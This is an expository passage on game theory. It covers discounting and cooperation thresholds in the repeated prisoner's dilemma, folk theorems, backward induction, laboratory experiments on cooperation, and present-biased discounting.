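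Against tit for tat, comparing only permanent cooperation with permanent defection gives a threshold of 1/2, the same as for grim trigger. This comparison omits defecting every other round, which is the best plan for δ just below and just above 1/2. At δ = 0.6, Row should cooperate with a grim-trigger player but defect every other round against a tit-for-tat player. Because tit for tat is more forgiving, an opponent must be more patient to be deterred by it.

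The same calculations show that two tit-for-tat players are not in a subgame perfect equilibrium for any δ. Cooperating at the start is worthwhile only if δ is at least 2/3. After a lone defection, tit for tat requires retaliation, which leads to alternation and is at least as good as forgiving only if δ is at most 2/3. Together, these conditions require δ to be exactly 2/3. But after both players have defected, tit for tat requires permanent defection, while a player who cooperated once would start an alternation worth 5δ/(1 − δ²). Permanent defection is best only if δ is at most 1/4, which rules out 2/3.

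If the lone defector's payoff were 4 instead of 5, both thresholds would be 1/3, and the pair would be subgame perfect only at δ = 1/3. Kalai, Samet and Stanford, in *A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma*, derive the general conditions and find the same sensitivity to δ in all nontrivial equilibria of this reactive kind. They regard this as a reason to reject such equilibria as reasonable solutions, since a slight change in the players' patience would mean the strategies were no longer in equilibrium.

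### When the same record leads to different choices

An opponent who ignores history gives Row no reason to cooperate. Whether Column always cooperates, always defects or tosses a coin each round, V(C) and V(D) are equal, so defecting is best at every δ. Comparing this with the earlier cases gives Row's best reply to three opponents who all begin by cooperating:

| Column's strategy | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.6 | δ = 0.9 |
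|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Tit for tat | Defect | Alternate | Cooperate |
| Always cooperate | Defect | Defect | Defect |

Neither δ nor the forecast is enough to choose a column and a row at once. If Row has always cooperated, the record doesn't help much either, since all three opponents will have behaved identically. They differ only in how they would respond to a defection, and Row hasn't tried one. (Whether players can learn to forecast such responses is a separate problem.)

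Uncertainty about the opponent combines with discounting in a simple way. Suppose Row believes that Column is a grim-trigger player with probability p and an unconditional cooperator otherwise. If Row defects, the payoff is 5 now. In later rounds Row gets 1 against the first type and 5 against the second, or 5 − 4p on average. Cooperating for ever is at least as good when

3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ(5 − 4p), so pδ ≥ 1/2.

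At δ = 0.9, Row has to be about 56% sure that Column would retaliate. At δ = 0.6, Row has to be 83% sure, and below δ = 1/2 even certainty isn't enough. Halving the probability of retaliation has the same effect on this decision as halving δ.

### How far ahead the forecast matters

A player who gives later payoffs any positive weight has to predict later rounds, with or without discounting. For example, a player who counts ten rounds equally and ignores the rest still has to predict those ten. Discounting limits how far ahead the forecast matters, and it keeps the total payoff finite when play has no last round.

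The limit is easy to calculate. In the normalised average, round t has weight (1 − δ)δᵗ. The combined weight of everything from round k onwards is

(1 − δ)(δᵏ + δᵏ⁺¹ + δᵏ⁺² + …) = δᵏ

With δ = 0.9, the first 22 rounds carry about 90% of the weight and all later rounds carry the other 10%. The weight on the remaining rounds falls below 10% after 4 rounds at δ = 0.5, and after 230 at δ = 0.99. Since the stage payoffs range from 0 to 5, a wrong prediction of play after round 22 can change the normalised average by at most about half a point when δ = 0.9.

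Half a point can still reverse a close decision, so no single horizon is long enough for every choice. Against grim trigger at δ = 0.9, a player who defects gains 2, then loses 1.8 in the next round and 1.62 in the one after (both discounted to the present). Two rounds of punishment therefore outweigh the gain. At δ = 0.51 the discounted losses are 1.02, 0.52, 0.27 and so on, and their total exceeds the gain only in the fifth round of punishment. The less patient player has to look further ahead here because the decision is closer.

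### When a forecast makes no difference

A player who cares about later rounds doesn't need a detailed forecast of them if the current action doesn't change the continuation value, as in a large population. Modica (2025), in *notes for repeated games*, gives the simplest case, in which everyone plans to play the same stage-game equilibrium after every history. This plan is always a subgame perfect equilibrium, and Burkov and Chaib-draa's 2013 survey uses it to show that every repeated game has at least one such equilibrium.

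The player still has to predict whether the others will respond to its current move. A player who wrongly believes they won't will defect against a grim-trigger player and lose years of cooperation. But if the player knows they won't respond, the details of their future play don't matter to the current choice, though they may matter to a different one, such as whether to enter the game at all.

Prediction can also be unnecessary when δ is positive but small. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers Row's payoff by at least 1 in the current round. At most, it could raise Row's payoff in every later round from 1, which Row can always secure by defecting, to 5. That gain is worth at most 4δ/(1 − δ) now, which is less than 1 whenever δ is below 1/5. Row should then defect whatever strategy Column uses, and the payoff table is enough to show this. When δ is 1/5 or more, cooperating would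 be worthwhile against some opponents, so Row has to form some view of which kind of opponent Column is.

### Predicting a total without predicting the moves

The forecast doesn't have to take the form of a list of the opponent's future actions. *Q-learning* is a method by which a computer program stores an estimate of the value of each action in each situation and corrects it after every round. Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, consider it well suited to repeated games against an unknown opponent because it doesn't need a model of its environment. The prisoner's dilemma has no changing state of its own, but Crandall and Goodrich note that learners can treat the actions from recent rounds as one. After each action the program moves its stored value part of the way towards

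payoff just received + δ × highest stored value in the new situation

which is the recursion again, with a stored estimate in place of the continuation value. Suppose δ is 0.9, the opponent plays tit for tat, and the program has overestimated defection at 40. It defects, receives 5, and arrives in a situation whose best action has a stored value of 27. The target is 5 + 0.9 × 27 = 29.3. If the program corrects a tenth of the error each time, the estimate falls from 40 to 38.9. With enough experience of both actions it will settle near 29.3, just below the value of 30 for cooperating.

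The program's stored value of 29.3 predicts the discounted total of 5 now, 0 in the round when Row makes amends, and 3 in each round after that. This value is correct only because the opponent retaliates, but the program keeps no separate record of how the opponent behaves. If the opponent's strategy changes, the program can't recalculate the total and has to relearn it from new payoffs.

Whether such shortcuts can fully replace a model depends on how many different tasks a player has to manage. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies a single decision-maker, or agent, that can see the full state of its environment and has to reach many different goals in it. The paper proves that if the agent is competent at goals with many successive steps, anyone who observes its choices can reconstruct the probability that each action leads from one state to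 another.

The method uses either-or goals. For example, a button might open a door with probability 0.7. The agent's first action commits it to betting either that the door will open at most k times in the next ten presses or that it will open more than k times. A perfectly competent agent prefers "more than k" for every k up to 6 and "at most k" from 7 upwards. An observer can infer from the switch at 7 that the probability is close to 0.7, even if the agent has never represented that number separately. Longer sequences give finer estimates. For a perfectly competent agent and an event with probability 1/2, goals with 51 steps guarantee an error of at most 0.1.

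By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that a myopic agent, whose goals all concern only the next state, can choose optimally while its choices reveal nothing about the size of any transition probability. For example, if all actions had identical consequences, any choice would be optimal, whatever those consequences were. The contrast fits the recursion, but it doesn't mean that every far-sighted player must have a complete model. The theorem covers agents that can pursue a wide range of goals, whereas a player with one objective and a tit-for-tat opponent can manage with a few stored values. The theorem also shows only that the agent's choices contain information about transition probabilities, not that the agent plans with it.

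*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that randomise and to partially observable environments. Randomising makes the reconstruction less accurate but doesn't remove the need to learn about the environment. Partial observability brings the setting closer to a game, in which a player sees the opponent's actions but not the strategy behind them.

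An opponent with a fixed strategy can be treated as the environment, but both results assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes some familiar opponents. Tit for tat meets this assumption, because a player can defect, see what happens and then restore cooperation, but grim trigger never cooperates again after one defection. A player can therefore test a grim-trigger opponent's response to defection directly only by giving up cooperation in every later round.

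## What does a long future make possible, in theory and in the laboratory?

The threat of permanent defection in grim trigger can keep two patient players cooperating for ever. Similar threats can support many other arrangements, including some that are very bad for one of the players. Game theorists call the results that describe the full range of these arrangements *folk theorems*, because the first was well known in the field before anyone published it.

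### Which payoffs patience can support

Folk theorems are about average payoffs per round. A combination of averages is *feasible* if the players can reach it by mixing the outcomes of the stage game in some proportion. In the prisoner's dilemma used so far, if both players cooperate in half the rounds and both defect in the other half, each averages 2, so 2 each is feasible.

A player's *minimax payoff* is the lowest payoff the others can impose when the player makes the best reply to their actions. Column hurts Row most by defecting, but Row can still get 1 by defecting too, so the minimax payoff is 1 for both players. No equilibrium can give a player a lower average than this, because the player could do better by making the best reply in each round.

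Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, state the classical theorem. If the players are patient enough, any feasible combination of average payoffs that gives every player more than their minimax payoff can be achieved in some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The players follow a plan that produces those averages, and if one of them departs from it, the others hold that player to the minimax payoff forever.

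The plan can be unfair. Suppose both players cooperate for two rounds, then Row defects for three while Column keeps cooperating, and the cycle repeats. Row averages 4.2 per round and Column averages 1.2. If any departure from the plan leads to permanent defection, Column can expect only 1 per round after departing. At δ = 0.95, this is enough to deter Column from departing at any point in the cycle, so the plan is an equilibrium.

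The plan is also subgame perfect, because permanent mutual defection is an equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game. James Friedman used this kind of threat in 1971. As Fudenberg and Maskin present his result, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible combination of payoffs that gives everyone more than some Nash equilibrium of the stage game. If anyone deviates, the players switch to that equilibrium permanently.

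The range of equilibria can expand suddenly as patience increases. Fudenberg and Maskin give a prisoner's dilemma in which permanent defection is the only equilibrium when δ is below 1/2. At exactly 1/2, many other equilibria appear, including grim trigger. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, steady cooperation also becomes possible at δ = 1/2. Taking turns to exploit each other is already possible at δ = 1/4, where alternating becomes at least as good as permanent defection.

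### Who punishes a player who won't punish?

In the prisoner's dilemma, Friedman's theorem covers every payoff above the minimax, because mutual defection gives each player exactly the minimax payoff. In other games the stage-game equilibrium is better than that, so returning to it is a weaker punishment or no punishment at all. Fudenberg and Maskin use this example:

| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
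|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 1, 1 | 0, −2 |
| Row plays B | −2, 0 | −1, −1 |

Action A is always the best reply, so the only Nash equilibrium gives each player 1. Column can hold Row to 0 by playing B, but gets −2 while doing so. The minimax payoff is therefore 0, and a folk theorem should include an equilibrium in which each player averages only 0.1. For instance, both players could use a public random draw to play A together in 55% of rounds and B together in the rest. Threatening to return to the Nash equilibrium would not deter deviations, because both players would be better off there.

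When the draw calls for B, a player who chooses A instead gets 0 rather than −1, a gain of 1. In an older proof for players who don't discount, by Robert Aumann, Lloyd Shapley and Ariel Rubinstein, the other player imposes the minimax payoff until that gain is gone. This takes about ten rounds, because the offender loses 0.1 per round. But the punisher gets −2 per round instead of 0.1 and loses about 21 in total. The punisher will therefore go through with it only if threatened with more than 200 rounds of punishment, and whoever carries out that threat must be threatened with more than 4,000 rounds.

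Without discounting, each punishment can be longer than the last. With δ = 0.99, however, losing 0.1 in every later round reduces the present value of a player's payoffs by only 9.9, while punishing for ten rounds reduces it by about 20, so the punisher will refuse. A higher δ postpones the failure to a later level of punishment but never removes it.

Fudenberg and Maskin solve the problem for two players by making them carry out the punishment together. In this example, both play B for two rounds after any departure from the plan, then return to it. If either fails to play B, the two rounds start again. At δ = 0.99, a player who departs from the plan gains 1, then loses 1.1 in each of the next two rounds. A player who refuses to play B during the punishment also gains 1, but loses at least 1.08 in present value by delaying the return to the plan. No further threats are needed, because refusing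 to punish leads to the same punishment as the original departure.

This method can fail with three or more players, because they may not all be able to minimax one another at once. The theorem can also fail. Suppose three players each choose one of two actions, and all receive 1 if all three choices match and 0 otherwise. Any two of them can hold the third to 0 by choosing different actions, so the minimax payoff is 0. But Fudenberg and Maskin prove that no subgame perfect equilibrium gives an average payoff below 1/4, at any δ.

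In their proof, each player assigns a probability to the first action, and at least two of the three probabilities must lie on the same side of 1/2 (or equal it). The remaining player can choose the action those two favour and match both with probability at least 1/4. Let w be the lowest average payoff in any equilibrium. Some player can always get at least 1/4 now and an average of at least w afterwards, so w ≥ (1 − δ)/4 + δw, which gives w ≥ 1/4.

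All three players always receive the same payoff, so nobody can be rewarded for punishing someone else. Fudenberg and Maskin's *full-dimensionality* condition excludes such games by requiring the set of feasible payoffs to have as many dimensions as there are players, so that one player's payoff can be raised or lowered separately from the others'. The players can then hold an offender to the minimax payoff for a fixed number of rounds, after which everyone except the offender receives a small permanent bonus. A punisher who shirks loses the bonus and becomes the next target. Under this condition, the folk theorem holds for subgame perfect equilibrium with any number of players.

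### When players can't see everything

Punishment also depends on detecting cheating. Suppose a plan requires Row to toss a coin in each round, but Row secretly chooses the more profitable action every time. Column sees only Row's actions, and no single action proves that Row is cheating. In *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026), players run a statistical test on the record of past actions and switch permanently to punishment when the evidence is strong enough. With suitable tests, sufficiently patient players can come close to any feasible payoffs above the minimax.

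One version of the test limits the chance of ever punishing an innocent player, even over an infinite game. It deals only with offenders who keep the same probabilities in every round, and the resulting Nash equilibrium need not be subgame perfect. Another version tests separate blocks of rounds. It deters more elaborate departures and gives a form of subgame perfection that disregards very unlikely histories, but it has no overall limit on false accusations.

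*A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (Benso, 2025) studies players on a network who observe and send messages only to their direct neighbours. A folk theorem holds for all payoff functions that meet the full-dimensionality condition if and only if the network stays connected when any one player is removed. Four players in a ring meet this requirement, but four in a line don't, because a player in the middle could suppress or falsify news of an offence. In a ring, the news can also travel the other way round.

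Folk theorems can also apply when players are uncertain about the state of the world. *Folk Theorems for Social Learning* (2026) proves one for populations whose members choose between two actions and receive one of two signals about which of two states holds. The result applies as the population grows and δ approaches 1.

### How a known last round undoes cooperation

All of these results need future rounds in which players can punish each other. Suppose two players know that their prisoner's dilemma will last exactly 100 rounds. Nothing follows round 100, so both defect in it. In round 99 they know that both will defect in round 100 whatever happens now, so the continuation value is the same after either action and both defect again. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so defection in every round is the only subgame perfect equilibrium. Theorists call this argument *backward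 induction*, and it applies to any known, finite number of rounds.

Backward induction relies on the stage game having only one equilibrium. If there are several, the last rounds can serve as a reward or a punishment, as in the two-stage example with High and Low. Jean-Pierre Benoît and Vijay Krishna showed in 1985 that results close to the folk theorem can then hold in finitely repeated games. In the game from Magazinnik's lecture, the two equilibria differ by 2 per round, so one closing round can deter a deviation that gains up to 2, and four can deter one that gains up to 8. The number of closing rounds needed depends on the size of this gain rather than the length of the game, so they take up only a small part of a long game.

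It also relies on the players being sure of each other's motives. David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that a little doubt can restore cooperation for much of a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Maskin give a simple version of the argument. Suppose each player thinks there is a 10% chance that the other is committed to grim trigger whatever the payoffs, and a 90% chance that the other is an ordinary player who wants the highest total payoff, without discounting.

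With n rounds left, an ordinary player who defects gets at most 5 now and 1 in each later round, or n + 4 in total. A player who follows grim trigger gets 3n if the partner is committed. Otherwise the worst result is 0 now and 1 in each later round, or n − 1. Following grim trigger is therefore at least as good when

0.1 × 3n + 0.9 × (n − 1) ≥ n + 4, so n ≥ 24.5.

Ordinary players can therefore cooperate as long as at least 25 rounds remain. If the chance of a committed partner is only 1%, at least 250 rounds must remain, so they can still cooperate for about the first three quarters of a 1,000-round game. They cooperate to avoid revealing that they are ordinary, because both players would defect from then on.

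In *Refundable Deposits*, Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2026) restore cooperation without requiring players to be uncertain about each other's motives. After each round, players may leave money with a neutral intermediary, who returns it at the end unless the player has departed from the plan. With δ = 0.9, three rounds of the usual prisoner's dilemma are enough. Each player deposits 1 after the first round and 2 after the second, then gets the 3 back after the third. Defecting in the last round would gain 2 but lose the refund of 3. Defecting in the second round gives 5 + 0.9 = 5.9, while cooperating, making the deposit and receiving the refund gives 3 − 2 + 0.9 × (3 + 3) = 6.4. In the first round, cooperating gives 7.76 and defecting gives 6.71. Only the intermediary has to make a commitment, and not every pair of players can find one they trust.

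Changing what counts as an equilibrium can also explain cooperation in a finite game. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) considers players who each choose one probability of following grim trigger and apply it at every history. They can't plan to defect only in the last round, because raising the probability of defecting there raises it equally everywhere else. In a game of H rounds, a player who defects gains 2 immediately and loses 2 in every remaining round. On average (H − 1)/2 rounds remain, so the average loss is H − 1, and cooperation holds when H − 1 ≥ 2, or in games of at least three rounds. This explains cooperation only among people who don't treat the last round differently, and in experiments people clearly do.

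### Does the theory allow too much?

If players are patient, permanent defection, steady cooperation and the lopsided five-round cycle are all equilibria. The economist Jean Tirole called this abundance "an embarrassment of riches", as Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) recall in their survey of experiments, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*. Fudenberg and Maskin themselves wrote in 1993 that the theory was somewhat disappointing because it didn't make sharp predictions.

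Repeated games can have many equilibria because strategies can depend on what happened before. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) shows that if strategies ignore history, the only equilibria are those in which players choose a stage-game equilibrium in every round. Ruling out memory would make the predictions more precise, but it would also rule out retaliation, which is the main reason for studying repeated games.

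Economists often choose among the many equilibria by assuming that players will reach one that is best for them as a group. Others use evolutionary models, in which successful strategies spread through a population, but some of these models favour cooperation and others favour permanent defection. Early models in which players were unsure of their opponent's type had fewer equilibria. But Fudenberg and Maskin prove that in two-player games, different kinds of irrational opponent can produce nearly every payoff the folk theorem allows, even if such opponents are extremely rare. To narrow the range this way, a theorist would therefore need separate evidence about which kinds of irrationality exist.

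The theory is more specific when δ and the payoffs are fixed. An experimenter can then calculate the threshold for steady cooperation and test whether people respond to it, even if the theory can't predict which equilibrium they will choose above that threshold.

### Random endings in the laboratory

An experimenter can't run an infinite game, but can use a random draw after each round to decide whether to play another, so that δ is the chance of continuing. Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced this method in 1978 and found that first-round cooperation rose from 19% to 36% as the chance of continuing rose from 0.105 to 0.895. In their 1983 experiment, however, cooperation was 37% at a chance of 0.5 and only 29% at 0.895. The participants played against pre-programmed strategies instead of each other, and their earnings weren't proportional to their points. They also had little chance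 to learn, because they played only one repeated game under each set of conditions.

Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, corrected these problems in an experiment with 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. After each round, a participant rolled a four-sided die to decide whether play would continue. The chance of another round was 0, 1/2 or 3/4, for an expected length of one, two or four rounds. In other sessions, players knew that each game would last exactly one, two or four rounds. Players met a new partner for each game, and Dal Bó arranged the pairings so that a player's behaviour couldn't affect later partners even indirectly. This ruled out the contagious punishment that Ellison studied.

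The fixed-length games are essential to the design. If people cooperated more at 3/4 simply because they expected more rounds, they should cooperate just as much in a fixed game of four. The table gives the percentage of choices that were cooperative, after the first three games of each kind:

| Kind of game | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of continuing 3/4 | 46.2 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 34.6 |
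| Exactly four rounds | 34.6 | 21.6 | 19.0 | 10.6 |
| Chance of continuing 1/2 | 30.9 | 26.1 | 19.9 | 12.5 |
| Exactly two rounds | 13.3 | 6.9 | – | – |
| Exactly one round | 10.3 | – | – | – |

In the fourth round, players in the first two rows have already played the same number of rounds, but only those in the first row may have more to play. Players in the first row cooperate more than three times as often as those in the second. In games with a fixed number of rounds, cooperation in the last round is close to the rate in a single-round game. Over all rounds of the dice sessions, players cooperated 9% of the time in single-round games and 38% of the time when the chance of continuing was 3/4.

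In games with a fixed length of four rounds, more than a third of first-round choices were cooperative, although backward induction predicts none. Players moved closer to that prediction with experience, as cooperation across all four rounds fell from about 32% in the first game to 21% in the tenth. In games with a 3/4 chance of another round, cooperation rose from 40% to 46%.

The evidence from other games is less clear. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that Lugovskyy and colleagues, in a 2015 public-goods experiment, didn't find higher contributions when the game ended at random than when its length was fixed, although contributions fell more by the end in the fixed-length games.

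Dal Bó also tested whether people respond to the payoff thresholds. He used two prisoner's dilemmas in which a lone defector got 100 points and a betrayed cooperator got 10:

| | Both cooperate | Both defect | Cooperation possible from | Taking turns possible from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 65 each | 35 each | δ = 35/65 ≈ 0.54 | δ = 25/65 ≈ 0.38 |
| Game 2 | 75 each | 45 each | δ = 25/55 ≈ 0.45 | δ = 35/55 ≈ 0.64 |

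Both thresholds for cooperation come from the grim-trigger comparison in the previous section. In Game 1, a player who defects gains 35 once and then loses 30 in every later round, so cooperation requires 30δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 35. In Game 2, the gain is 25 and the later loss is still 30. When players take turns exploiting each other, the one about to be exploited compares getting 10 now and 100 next round with the payoff from mutual defection in both rounds.

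At δ = 1/2, mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium outcome only in Game 2, while taking turns is an equilibrium only in Game 1. Both players cooperated in 18.8% of rounds in Game 2 and 3.2% in Game 1. In single-round versions, both players hardly ever cooperated in either game, so the difference is unlikely to come from differences between the groups of participants. The prediction about taking turns had much weaker support. One player cooperated while the other defected in 28.6% of rounds in Game 1 and 25.5% in Game 2, which wasn't a statistically significant difference. The players couldn't talk to each other, and taking turns is harder to arrange without talking than steady cooperation is.

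### How experience changes behaviour

The survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette combines data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. They fitted a statistical model to the first round of each repeated game and used it to predict cooperation with the payoffs from Roth and Murnighan's 1978 experiment:

| Chance of continuing | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
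| 0.105 | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.895 | 62% | 69% | 81% |

In the first game, raising the chance of continuing from 0.105 to 0.895 increases predicted cooperation by only 13 percentage points. By the fifteenth game, the increase is 61 points. This helps explain the modest effects in the early experiments, whose participants had no chance to learn over a series of games. The model is fitted only to the first round, but in the survey the effect of the chance of continuing on joint cooperation lasts until the final round.

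People don't always cooperate when steady cooperation is an equilibrium. By the fifteenth game, participants cooperated in about 53% of first rounds when it was an equilibrium and in 17% when it wasn't. Cooperation also varied widely among the conditions where it was an equilibrium. At δ = 0.875, for example, participants cooperated in 86% of first rounds of the seventh game under one set of conditions, but in only about a third under two others. Assuming that players will find the best equilibrium is therefore a poor way to predict their behaviour.

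### Strategic uncertainty

The grim-trigger threshold leaves out one of the four payoffs, what a player gets for cooperating when the other defects. This payoff doesn't matter if both players are certain to use grim trigger, because neither is ever betrayed. But a real participant can't be sure what a stranger will do. Dal Bó and Fréchette measure this *strategic uncertainty* by how confident a player has to be that the other will cooperate before cooperating is worthwhile.

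Suppose Row believes that Column uses grim trigger with probability p and always defects otherwise. If Column uses grim trigger, Row gains (4δ − 2)/(1 − δ) in total by using it too instead of always defecting. If Column always defects, using grim trigger costs Row 1, because Row gets 0 instead of 1 in the first round and both defect from then on. Cooperating is at least as good when

p × (4δ − 2)/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 − p, so p ≥ (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1).

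This applies when δ is at least 1/2. Row has to be certain that Column will cooperate when δ is 0.5, but only 50% sure when it is 0.6, 20% at 0.75 and 6% at 0.9. Theorists call cooperation *risk dominant* when being 50% sure is enough. In the usual prisoner's dilemma, cooperation becomes an equilibrium at δ = 0.5 but isn't risk dominant until δ = 0.6. If the betrayed cooperator got −10 instead of 0, cooperation would still become an equilibrium at 0.5, but it wouldn't be risk dominant until about 0.87.

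In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) tested this measure with 266 students at New York University. Each student played between 23 and 77 repeated games under one of six sets of conditions. When one player defected and the other cooperated, the defector got 50 points and the cooperator got 12. Mutual defection gave each player 25 points, and mutual cooperation gave each 32, 40 or 48, depending on the conditions.

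| Chance of continuing | Payoff for mutual cooperation | Belief needed to cooperate | First-round cooperation, all games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | No belief is enough | 9.8% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 81% | 25.6% |
| 1/2 | 40 | 72% | 18.7% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 38% | 39.0% |
| 3/4 | 40 | 27% | 61.1% |
| 3/4 | 48 | 16% | 85.1% |

With one exception, cooperation rises as the required belief falls. The differences between the groups also grow with experience. In the first row, where cooperation isn't an equilibrium, first-round cooperation fell from 29% at the beginning to under 6% after more than a hundred rounds of play. In the next two rows combined, where cooperation is an equilibrium but not risk dominant, the rate fell from 31% to 22%. In the last three rows combined, it rose from 47% to 71%. Even in those rows, cooperation fell in three of the nine sessions, so risk dominance isn't sufficient either.

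A player's own history matters too. In the survey's combined data, people whose last partner began by cooperating were 12 percentage points more likely to begin the next game by cooperating, usually with a different person. They were about six points more likely to do so if the last game had lasted 15 rounds instead of five. The effect of the partner's first move makes sense if people revise their estimate of how many others will cooperate. The effect of the game's length is harder to explain, because most participants in Dal Bó's follow-up test could correctly estimate how long a game would last on average. A long game may still have taught them how much cooperation could be worth.

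### What do people expect their partners to do?

Most of these experiments record only what people do. Different strategies can produce the same actions, so researchers have to infer people's plans. Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey combines statistical estimates with experiments that asked participants to submit a full strategy. Always defecting, grim trigger and tit for tat together account for a majority of the strategies in 15 of 17 sets of conditions. Unconditional cooperation is rare. Tit for tat is popular even though two players who use it are generally not in a subgame perfect equilibrium. Many people therefore make threats that the theory doesn't count as credible, and their partners may still believe them.

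*Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026) examines players' forecasts directly. Its 394 participants at Purdue University played 25 repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a continuation probability of 0.75 and the payoffs from the 2011 experiment. They chose among ten strategies and guessed their opponents' strategies, without learning whether the guesses were right. With both the choices and the guesses, researchers can distinguish people who cooperate because they expect retaliation from those who would have cooperated anyway.

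A partner's identity could also affect these expectations. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people play seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas against an AI, with an 80% chance of another round after each round. The researchers reset the AI before each game, so it has no memory of earlier ones. Participants can influence its behaviour only within the current game, as with a new human partner.

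Players may not need careful forecasts to produce the patterns seen so far. Fudenberg and Karreskog (2022), in *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, used data from 161 sessions and 2,612 participants to test a simple rule. In their model, a player who begins a game by cooperating or defecting becomes more likely to begin the same way again if the game's total payoff is better than mutual defection would have given, and less likely if it is worse. After the first round of each game, everyone follows a fixed rule based only on the previous round's outcome.

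The six-parameter model predicted average cooperation in new sessions slightly better than the machine-learning methods the researchers tried. Its mean squared prediction error was 73% lower than that of a constant guess. The players in the model don't forecast, but they respond to the total payoff from a whole game. When δ is high, players who cooperate with each other earn more over the game, so they become more likely to start the next game by cooperating.

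Fudenberg and Karreskog also used the model to simulate 10,000 games in groups of 14 people. With a continuation probability of 1/2 and a payoff of 48 for mutual cooperation, the middle 90% of simulated groups ended with cooperation rates between 0% and 79%. For groups of 1,000, the range was 24% to 56%. When every game in those larger groups lasted exactly its expected number of rounds, the range narrowed to between 44% and 49%. Most of the variation between large groups therefore came from chance differences in how long their games lasted.

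## Does it matter how later rewards are weighted?

The cooperation thresholds tested in the laboratory assume that the players share one discount factor, that it applies equally at every delay, and that everyone knows its value. But people may give extra weight to immediate rewards, one player may be more patient than another, or the players may not know exactly how patient anyone is. Some theorists drop the discount factor and count all rounds equally. Each of these changes affects which arrangements players can sustain, and a player who is biased towards the present also has to predict their own later choices.

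### Plans that a player later abandons

Exponential discounting is the usual name for discounting by a constant δ. Here it is beside two alternatives:

| Weighting | Now | 1 round away | 2 rounds away | 3 rounds away | Each weight divided by the one before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.73 | Always 0.9 |
| Hyperbolic, 1/(1 + k) for k rounds of delay | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.5, 0.67, 0.75, … |
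| Present-biased, β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.45, then always 0.9 |

The present-biased weights use a second factor, β, which lies between 0 and 1 and multiplies everything after the current round:

uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …)

If β is 1, this is exponential discounting. If β is below 1, delaying a payoff from now until the next round reduces its weight by more than any later delay of the same length. *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth* (Phelps and Pollak, 1968) used such weights for generations that care about later generations, but less than about themselves. *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Laibson, 1997) applied them to a single person. Experiments on animals and people had suggested hyperbolic weights, and the β and δ version has their main feature and is almost as easy to work with as exponential discounting.

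With β = 0.5 and δ = 1, these weights produce a reversal like the one described earlier. In round 0 the player plans to wait for 150 in round 6 instead of taking 100 in round 5, but takes the 100 when round 5 arrives. (δ can equal 1 here because there are only two payments to compare.) Laibson's lecture *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (2010) gives an everyday example: would you prefer a 15-minute massage now or a 20-minute one in an hour, and would you choose differently if both were a week further away?

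A present-biased player may not carry out today's best plan, so the value of waiting depends on what the player will actually do later. Suppose β and δ are the same as before, and the player can cash in once, for 100 in round 0, 150 in round 1 or 225 in round 2. In round 0, these are worth 100, 75 and 112.5 to the player, so a player who expects to hold out for the 225 waits. But in round 1, the 225 is still worth only 112.5, so the player takes the 150. A player who foresees this in round 0 knows that waiting leads to the 150, which is worth only 75 in round 0, and takes the 100 immediately.

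Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, called a person who doesn't foresee such reversals a "spendthrift". A person who does foresee them can plan consistently or precommit. Consistent planning means choosing the best plan among those the person will actually follow, which here leads to the 100. Precommitment means removing the later choice, and in round 0 the player would give up as much as 12.5 to be certain of holding out for the 225. Strotz himself precommitted by taking his salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest on the earlier payments. He thought people didn't precommit more often because they were unsure what they would want later and what opportunities would arise.

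Foresight can leave a player with less money. In the example, a player who fails to predict the later choice ends up with 150, while one who predicts it gets 100. Getting 100 is better only by the weights the player has in round 0, and Strotz doubted that the question of whose weights should count had a good answer.

Laibson models one person as a series of players, one for each period, and looks for a subgame perfect equilibrium among them. In the model, selling an illiquid asset takes one period, so today's player can use it to keep money out of reach of tomorrow's player. More than two thirds of the $28.5 trillion in domestic assets that American households held at the end of 1994 was illiquid, mostly in pensions, housing, land and businesses. But Laibson acknowledges that people also hold such assets for other reasons, including high returns, so this share doesn't show how much they value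 commitment.

### Present bias between two players

In the standard prisoner's dilemma, a present-biased player facing grim trigger compares

3 + 3βδ/(1 − δ) with 5 + βδ/(1 − δ).

Defecting gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later round, so cooperating is at least as good when

βδ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1.

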